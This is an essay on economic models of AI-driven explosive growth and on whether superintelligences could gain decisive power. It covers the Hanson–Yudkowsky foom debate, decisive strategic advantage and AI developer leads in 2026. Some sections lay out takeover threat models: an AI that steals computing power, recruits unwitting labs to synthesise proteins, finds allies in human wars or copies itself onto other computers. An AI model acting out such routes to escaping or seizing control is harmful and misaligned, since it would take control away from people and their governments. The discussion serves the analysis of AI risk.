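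Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production affects growth more reliably than automating research alone. If machines do all the production, growth can be fast even when technology doesn't improve. Goods still need human workers if machines do only the research, and the effect then depends on how quickly ideas run out. With returns to research of a third, the figure for the American economy, automated research raises the long-run growth rate of technology only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, or from 0.33% to 0.5% a year if the population grows 1% a year. Growth becomes explosive only if returns exceed 1, the same condition as for software alone.

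Automated research could still bring a large boom first. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, matching the entire human research workforce, if AI software used computing power as efficiently as the brain does. That capacity had been doubling about every ten months. Such a boom might also produce the machines that automate everything else.

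They add that full automation may not require cheap robots. As long as someone can build a machine that does all human work at *some* price, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying. This argument is persuasive about the very long run, but it doesn't show when full automation would happen. An economy could also remain only partly automated, with the stock of machines growing quickly while consumption grows slowly because consumers mostly want things that only people provide.

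### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

Hanson worked out the transition from one kind of economy to the other well before these papers. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a general-audience article in IEEE Spectrum, he pictures all tasks as a landscape, with the most human ones on the high ground and an ocean of machine tasks below. The water rises as machines get better or cheaper. It floods some human jobs but makes the remaining ones more valuable, just as cheap mass-produced cars raised the pay of car designers. If the water reaches a wide plateau, where many jobs need about the same ability, a small further rise floods them all.

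The picture helps explain why economists who look at the same history disagree. Jones and Tonetti see a slope that gets steeper towards the top, so the last tasks take longest to automate. An AI that learns whatever a person can learn would be more like water reaching the edge of the plateau, with the remaining tasks automated at nearly the same time.

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* puts this into a standard growth model. As long as computers are expensive, they only complement human workers, and wages rise with output. Once a computer that can do a person's job costs less than hiring the person, employers can add as many machines as they want. Wages then fall along with the price of computers, though people who own a share of the machines can still become much richer.

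He assumes that the human population grows 1.5% a year, that general technology improves 1% a year, and that computer prices halve every two years. Before the transition, output grows 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Afterwards, it grows 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. If computer prices halved only every four years, growth after the transition would be about 25% a year, still far above anything in economic history.

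The increase comes entirely from the number of artificial workers and their falling price. None of them has to be smarter than a person. Hanson objected in 1998 that a jump in intelligence would bring only a one-time gain, and his model is consistent with that because it relies on the number of minds continuing to grow. The model supports More's choice of variables but counts against his conclusion, since greater numbers alone could make an economy grow much faster than what he called impressively swift improvement.

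Hanson also modelled a case in which people keep some jobs, so human labour's share of output falls from 25% to 5% instead of to zero. The doubling time rose only from 18 months to 27. Jones and Tonetti would expect a much larger slowdown, again because they assume a different σ. Hanson's main model sets σ at 1, so enough machine work can always make up for a shortage of human work, and the remaining human jobs can slow growth but can't cap output. Jones and Tonetti's assumption fits the evidence better over years, since extra accountants can't replace an absent surgeon. Over decades, people find ways to do without scarce services, so a value closer to Hanson's becomes easier to defend.

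He chose this version because it is conservative. When he let technology improve with experience instead of at a fixed rate, lowering the human share from 25% to 24% was enough to make growth accelerate for ever, so the model is too sensitive to be a good guide to exact thresholds.

### Links between software, chips and the rest of research

Better technology raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more equipment, which raises output again. The total gain depends on equipment's share of production. Doubling the level of technology eventually raises output 2.8-fold if that share is one-third, and eightfold if it is two-thirds.

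Now suppose that machines also do all the research, and that spending on them grows in line with output. With λ = 1 and β = 3, a doubling of technology makes further progress eight times as hard. Research effort that grows 2.8-fold can't keep up with this, but research effort that grows eightfold just can. Growth therefore keeps accelerating if

r + a > 1

where r is the returns to research and a is the share of production that machines account for. Erdil and Besiroglu use an r of 0.32, so their threshold for a is 0.68. Neither full automation of production nor an r above 1 is necessary, though the formula sets σ at 1 and so leaves out weak links.

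*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to an economy with many kinds of research. It describes two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one field makes research in others more productive. For example, better AI software designs better chips, which run more AI. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning its rate keeps rising, if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

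An example with invented numbers shows why the links matter. Suppose a doubling of software quality helps researchers enough to produce another 0.8 of a doubling in software and 0.4 of a doubling in chips before progress falls back to its old pace. A doubling in chips produces 0.5 of a doubling in software and 0.2 of a doubling in chips. Neither field could sustain an acceleration alone, because a doubling in either one leads to less than one further doubling in the same field.

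| Round | Further doublings in software | Further doublings in chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.43 |

Together, they produce slightly more in each round than in the last. Robots could add another loop by building laboratories, chip factories and more robots. Estimates of r for software alone, which cluster around 1, may therefore understate the chance of an explosion if the slower loops have time to work.

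Davidson and colleagues fit a simple simulation to recent trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and automation elsewhere is at just 5%, the simulated economy reaches a Singularity, in the strict sense, within six years.

The argument assumes that AI does all software research, which is demanding because AI was still far from that in 2026. Growth can't literally become infinite, since any minimum delay in the feedback loops keeps it finite. The remaining claim is that growth could become extremely fast within a few years of full automation in one industry. The weakest part of this claim is its treatment of bottlenecks.

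Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if machines take over tasks fast enough. The weak-link model gives an idea of how fast that is. With σ at 0.3 and a fixed human workforce, output can grow 30% a year only if the remaining human tasks shrink by about 17% a year. In Jones and Tonetti's data, they shrank by about 2% a year. The faster pace is possible, since AI could take over many mental tasks quickly, but automation would have to proceed about eight times as fast as it has historically, in physical work as well.

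Jones and Tonetti's fast path also has research that improves itself and ends in an explosion. They measure the strength of this feedback with a number that must exceed 1 for growth to explode. It is 0.95 when machines improve at their usual pace and 2.06 when they all improve as fast as computers do. Even at 2.06, the explosion takes about forty years, compared with six for Davidson and colleagues. An economy can therefore meet the condition for explosive growth decades before growth explodes, though on this path people would notice faster growth much sooner.

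### Regulation, energy, land and slow construction

Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections to explosive growth in the loose sense. They give about even odds that widespread automation followed by such growth will occur by the end of the century, but warn against confidence in that figure.

They consider regulation one of the more serious obstacles. Governments could restrict large training runs, limit the data that companies may use, or reserve certain work for people. In an economy with weak links, a task that the law reserves for people limits output as much as one that machines can't do. They reply that the economic and military rewards would be too large to give up, and that training AI gets cheaper every year, so enforcement would need ever more surveillance. More used the example of nuclear power, which regulation held back, but they compare AI to nuclear weapons, which spread despite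 international agreements. They also point out that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, and that smugglers got both out until Parliament gave up in the 1840s.

The English case shows how hard it is to keep a technology away from foreigners. It is less relevant to a government that restricts the use of machines at home, where it can inspect hospitals, courts and building sites. A regulation can also affect the pace of change without lasting for decades. A five-year delay would matter little by 2100 but could turn a rapid takeoff into a gradual one.

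Economists worry less about land and energy than one might expect. Trammell and Korinek point out that natural resources earn less than 5% of income, and that this share has not risen noticeably. If fixed resources keep a 5% share while machines do everything else, a 1% annual improvement in technology supports growth of about 20% a year, compared with about 1.5% today. That calculation again assumes other inputs can replace land fairly easily. If they can't, land limits output and growth eventually stops.

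Trammell and Korinek note that people use less than a five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight brings to the Earth's surface. But if energy use doubled every 1.7 years, like the equipment in the earlier example, a five-thousandfold margin would last only about 21 years. Well before then, the pace of growth would depend on how fast anyone could build solar panels and power lines.

Slow construction is the objection closest to More's own. Erdil and Besiroglu find that even if investment takes a few years to turn into working AI systems, the predicted growth rate falls only slightly. In the example with 40% growth, delays lower growth considerably more. In the table, the wait between paying for new equipment and switching it on is fixed.

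| Wait before new equipment works | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 1.7 years |
| 1 year | 28% | 2.5 years |
| 3 years | 19% | 3.7 years |
| 5 years | 14% | 4.8 years |
| 10 years | 9% | 7.3 years |

A three-year wait cuts the growth rate by more than half. More was right that slow building would hold back a superintelligence, but an economy that doubled every four years would still grow about six times as fast as the world economy does now. Slow construction rules out transforming the world within weeks, but it could still happen within a decade or two if machines can do all the work.

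Most of the conditions for such growth did not hold in 2026.

| Condition | Effect if it holds | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do nearly all mental work, including research | Ends the shortage of thinking, but physical tasks still cap output | No. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours |
| Robots can do nearly all physical work, including making robots and chips | Turns labour into something owners can accumulate | No. Even Bayesian Investor expected such robots only around 2030 |
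| Machines take over about 17% of the remaining human tasks each year | Allows output to grow 30% a year despite weak links | Not in the data up to 2023, which show about 2% |
| Machines do all research, and r + a exceeds 1 | Makes growth keep accelerating | No. The sum was about 0.75, with an r of a third and equipment earning 42% of income in 2023 |
| $1 of equipment produces about $1 a year, and owners reinvest half | Doubles the economy in about two years, once machines do all the work | No. Equipment produces about $0.40 a year with human help, and owners reinvest about a fifth of output |
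| Land and energy stay cheap | Keeps fixed resources from slowing growth much | Probably, since natural resources earned under 5% of income |
| The law lets machines work without human approval | Removes bottlenecks that no technology can | Only in part. Medicine, auditing and aviation still need a qualified person to sign off |

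## Whether a few superintelligences could gain power faster than others can respond

Slow construction, regulation and a shortage of customers hold a superintelligence back only if it has to work through the rest of the economy. Max More assumed in 1998 that it would have to, because it would need money and people's cooperation. Gregory Benford took a similar view in the same symposium. He expected most of humanity to take no part in a Singularity, but thought the people who took part would still depend on everyone else for physical power and would have to protect themselves from those who envied them.

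Benford also wrote that "a simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular. In the strict sense of "singularity", this is true only if the resistance is strong enough and starts early enough. In the earlier example with p = 2, technology starts at 1 and becomes infinite at year 10. Suppose that opposition and breakdowns destroy 10% of it each year. If they begin at the start, they cancel the growth, and technology stays at 1 for ever. If they begin at year 9, when technology has reached 10, they delay the singularity by less than three weeks. So people may be able to stop a superintelligence, but perhaps only if they act before it looks dangerous.

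### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether a single AI project could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind, a scenario they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. It keeps the main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in all of history had changed the growth rate of the world economy.

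The closest real case Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools for building better tools. Six years later, his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its inventions had not made it radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

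Yudkowsky thought the important difference was how quickly a competitor could feed its output into its next round of work. An AI could use its gains to make its own mind larger and faster, whereas a better computer mouse did not give Engelbart's engineers better brains. He cited the origin of life and the rise of humans as precedents because in both, the winners left everything else far behind.

Hanson also listed factors that widen or narrow the leader's advantage over its competitors. Leads grow when quality depends on a few crucial choices, when winning once makes it easier to win again, and when whoever seizes a resource first can easily defend it. They shrink when firms buy from one another, share standards or find out what their rivals are doing. Hanson thought farming and industry had produced much smaller leads than the origin of life, mainly because information had come to spread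 more easily between competitors. Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list but put most weight on self-improvement.

The history of AI since then supports each of them in part. In *Superintelligence 7*, a post for an online reading group, Katja Grace (2014) quotes Hanson as saying that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, did make a huge difference. But Google researchers published it in 2017, and other companies soon built on it, so even a hugely important insight may not give its discoverers a lasting lead.

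### Returns on thinking about thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast his side of the debate as a question about investment, asking how much more mental work an AI gets back when it uses its mental work to build a better mind.

He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started up in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the physicists shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. They had that much time only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the same multiplication had come from immediate neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same fourteen doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds.

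Yudkowsky's uranium example shows the difference between the strength of a feedback loop and its speed, though he did not claim that AI behaves like uranium. People could know that each AI improvement leads to more than one further improvement and still not know how long they have to respond, because that also depends on the generation time, which is how long one improvement takes to lead to the next.

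Yudkowsky sketched three outcomes:

- **Fizzle:** returns are so poor that millions of AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little more than one would.
- **Combustion:** AI gradually speeds up the whole economy until it doubles every month to every year. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, and thought it would give people some chance to react.
- **Explosion:** one AI improves its own software and buys or steals far more computing power, so it doesn't have to wait for new chip factories.

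In the explosion scenario, the AI emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular machinery. This is a direct answer to More, because the AI needs only a little cooperation, from people who don't know what they are helping to build.

The story also assumes that a superintelligence could design working machinery with very few experiments. In the story, the AI has to solve protein structure prediction before it sends its emails. AlphaFold has since largely solved that problem, and no molecular factories have followed. But AlphaFold is a narrow tool, so their absence doesn't refute the scenario.

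Yudkowsky also asked why the most advanced country doesn't pull further and further ahead of the next, and answered that knowledge crosses borders. Our ancestors pulled away from chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzees. By the same reasoning, one AI project could pull away if there were few projects, they kept their methods secret, and their AIs were too different to use one another's improvements. Leads would stay small if there were many similar AIs and the owner of an innovation earned more by selling it than by keeping it private.

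Yudkowsky still leaned towards a single winner. But he conceded that chess programs had improved faster once programmers shared their code, and said that this and Hanson's arguments had moved him significantly towards taking the alternative seriously.

More's argument might also fail in a world where many AIs trade with each other. Yudkowsky pointed out that AIs could exchange improvements among themselves and leave people out, since nobody can install a new algorithm in a human brain. Each superintelligence would still need cooperation, as More said, but could get it from other superintelligences.

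### Decisive strategic advantage

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources that is big enough to achieve complete world domination. Whether the first project gets one depends largely on how long the takeoff lasts compared with that project's lead over the second. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom found that leading projects in the past were typically a few months to a few years ahead. A takeoff that lasted days would probably be over before the second project began its own, while one that lasted decades would give rivals plenty of time to copy the leader.

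In a takeoff of intermediate length, a second project may start before the first has finished and still end up far behind. Suppose two projects follow the p = 2 curve, one starting three months after the other. At year 5, the leader is at 2 and the follower at 1.9. Four days before year 10, the follower is still only three months behind, but the leader is at 1,000 and the follower at 38.

A lead also becomes more valuable if progress is simply faster. The table converts leads into years of progress at today's pace.

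| Lead over the next project | If progress is 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 3 weeks | 10 weeks | 1.9 years |
| 3 months | 9 months | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| 7 months | 1.8 years | 5.8 years | 58 years |

Davidson and Houlden put the chance of more than ten years of AI progress in a single year at about 20%. At that pace, a three-month lead would equal at least 2.5 years of progress at today's rate. That could be decisive in a conflict fought mainly with software, but is less likely to be if the leader first has to build factories, which gives the others time to catch up. The leader would also be the first to slow down as software approached its limits.

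Paul Christiano, who proposed the test for a slow takeoff, disagreed with Bostrom in a guest contribution to Grace's post. He argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group with a lead still does less research than the rest of the world combined. The group also usually sells or leases its technology, which is worth more when more people use it. To outcompete the world, a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become something like 10,000 times as productive. Christiano thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely.

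Kokotajlo (2019) describes and argues against a version of this view in which slightly weaker rivals form coalitions against the leader. Coalitions are a serious obstacle to a leader with a modest advantage, but they would be much less effective if that advantage grew faster than governments could negotiate.

The figure of 10,000 also rests on the assumption that a project must outproduce the world to control it. One reader replied to Christiano that it might be enough to outmatch the world's armies or to steal wealth faster than others create it. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, so governments would be more likely to confiscate a rich AI company's assets than the company would be to steal theirs. This argument is good for companies with offices and bank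 accounts, but weaker for software that can copy itself onto other people's computers.

### A project that grows tenfold a year

Suppose a project starts with 0.01% of world output, a little over $10 billion a year, and grows tenfold every year. Its output would match today's world output in four years. If everyone else's output grew by 3% a year, the project would at that point produce about 47% of the total.

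| Year | Output, compared with today's world output | What the project would need from outsiders | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | Chips, electricity, investors and customers | Suppliers, lenders or its own staff |
| 1 | 0.1% | Many more data centres, with permission to build them | Power companies, planners, and governments that control chip exports |
| 2 | 1% | A large share of the world's new chips, and factories of its own | Rival buyers, tax authorities and competition regulators |
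| 3 | 10% | Mines, ports and land in many countries, and customers for a vast range of products | Governments, by confiscation or force |
| 4 | 100% | Little, if its machines do all the work and can defend themselves | Perhaps nobody |

If the project grew only by building equipment and reinvesting the proceeds, it would need 27 years to match today's world output. That assumes growth of 40% a year, the fastest rate in the earlier examples of machines that make machines. To match world output in four years, the project would have to make existing machines vastly more valuable or take over what other people have built.

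Christiano described how a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% if its resources suddenly became much more valuable than everyone else's. He thought this unlikely, and less likely still if people saw it coming. Investors who expected AI to become that valuable would buy into it early, and governments would take an interest. Resistance would be easiest early on, but investors and governments would then have to accept the forecast before the evidence was clear.

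The table may make outsiders look more united than they would be. In the discussion under Grace's post, Joshua Fox cited Cortés and Pizarro, who overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires with a few hundred men each. Others objected that smallpox and other diseases helped the Spanish, and that local rebels joined them in large numbers. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies too, for instance by advising one side in a human war.

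The objection about local allies makes the example more relevant to More's premise, because the Spanish did need cooperation. They got it from people who expected to benefit but then lost their independence. A superintelligence's need for cooperation protects people only if they can see what their cooperation will lead to and enough of them refuse.

Rivals may also act before a takeoff begins. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares superintelligence to a nuclear monopoly. A country that gets the weapon first is tempted to use it while it still can, and a country about to fall behind is tempted to attack before the weapon is ready. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world, which is some evidence that a lead of several years need not bring control. But the Americans had few bombs at first and chose not to gamble on a war.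 A superintelligence might have better weapons and be more willing to take risks.

### Leads between AI developers in 2026

Open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run, give a rough idea of how quickly advances spread. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long these models took to match earlier scores by the best closed ones. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best public models, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

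Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public test questions, so scores on those tests may make followers look closer than they are.

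There is little sign that leads are growing. Epoch AI's *open weights vs closed weights models* put the average lag of open models behind closed ones at three months when GPT-5 was a leading model. In September 2026, the software organisation Mozilla estimated the lag at 4.4 months on METR's time horizon, as Tom's Hardware reported in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. By Mozilla's figures, the time horizon of open models was doubling every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5. At those rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months. This estimate is unreliable because a small error in either doubling time would change it a lot.

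Catching up also seems cheaper than leading. Interconnects' *kimi k3 the open weights escalation* notes that Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi, came close to Anthropic and OpenAI with far fewer resources, which supports Hanson's view that information leaks. But a follower that matches the leader's quality can still have much less power if it remains far behind on More's other variable, the number of superintelligences at work. Mozilla's suggested set-up for running Kimi K3 uses at least 64 AI chips, and a company with a hundred times as many chips can run about a hundred times as many copies.

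Unreleased models may make a leading company's advantage larger than it appears. In November, OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text. They show a further improvement from GPT-6.2 to its next internal model, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz. If a leading company's best internal model is three months ahead of its public one, a rival's model that trails the public one by three months is six months behind the internal one. The rival may have an unreleased model too, so the gap between the two companies could still be three months.

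Anthropic and OpenAI both reached two of the biggest mathematical results of autumn 2026, one within the same month and the other on the same day, which allows a rare comparison of their internal models. Either company may have timed an announcement to match the other's, but such close timing would be hard to explain if one of them were far ahead in mathematics.

### Claude Mythos Preview

A short lead could most easily become dangerous in computer security. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its new model Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at hacking than earlier models, to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but it was unclear how much better the model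 was at finding flaws in practice.

Being seven months ahead of the trend meant that defenders who had planned for steady progress had seven months less than they expected. It did not necessarily mean a seven-month lead over every rival, because another company could have been ahead of the trend too.

On 9 June, about two months after the restricted release, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. If that lag also applied to Mythos Preview, people could have downloaded a model with similar hacking ability, and without Anthropic's safeguards, by about November.

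Anthropic behaved much as Hanson and Christiano would have predicted. It shared its advantage with selected organisations, then sold a version of it to the public. This is good evidence of how a company that needs customers uses a lead of a few months, but poor evidence of how a government would use one in wartime, or how an AI pursuing power for itself would.

### Harm, control and growth

More's claim was about how fast the economy and technology develop, but a few superintelligences could do great harm while leaving both almost unchanged. Someone who uses AI to shut down a power grid needs no factories and reduces economic output. Defenders have to fix every important weakness, because an attacker needs only one.

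Taking control is harder than causing harm, because the leader has to prevent everyone else from responding, including people with AI systems of their own. But taking control doesn't require much economic growth. If a few superintelligences helped one government disable its rivals' weapons and data centres, world output might even fall that year. In that case, More would have been right that a few superintelligences don't speed up the economy much, but wrong that they make no dramatic difference.

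*The free world must prevail*, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, predicts that superintelligence will bring decisive economic and military advantages. The two could arrive years apart, because an economic advantage big enough to dominate the world would take a lot of construction, while better software could improve weapons and intelligence services a state already has.

The economy could also grow explosively without anyone gaining control. Grace points out that AI could outperform all of humanity and still give nobody a decisive advantage, if different people controlled different copies. Bostrom used the term "multipolar" for a world that no single agent takes over. According to *Superintelligence 17*, another of Grace's posts, Hanson was perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that this outcome is more likely.

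Economic statistics would therefore give little warning of a takeover, so governments would have to watch the AI projects themselves. In Grace's summary, Bostrom expected this to be fairly easy for very large projects but hard for small ones designed to be secret from the start. The leading developers of 2026 are easy to find because they need enormous data centres to train their models. Finding everyone who runs a stolen or downloaded model on a few dozen chips would be much harder.
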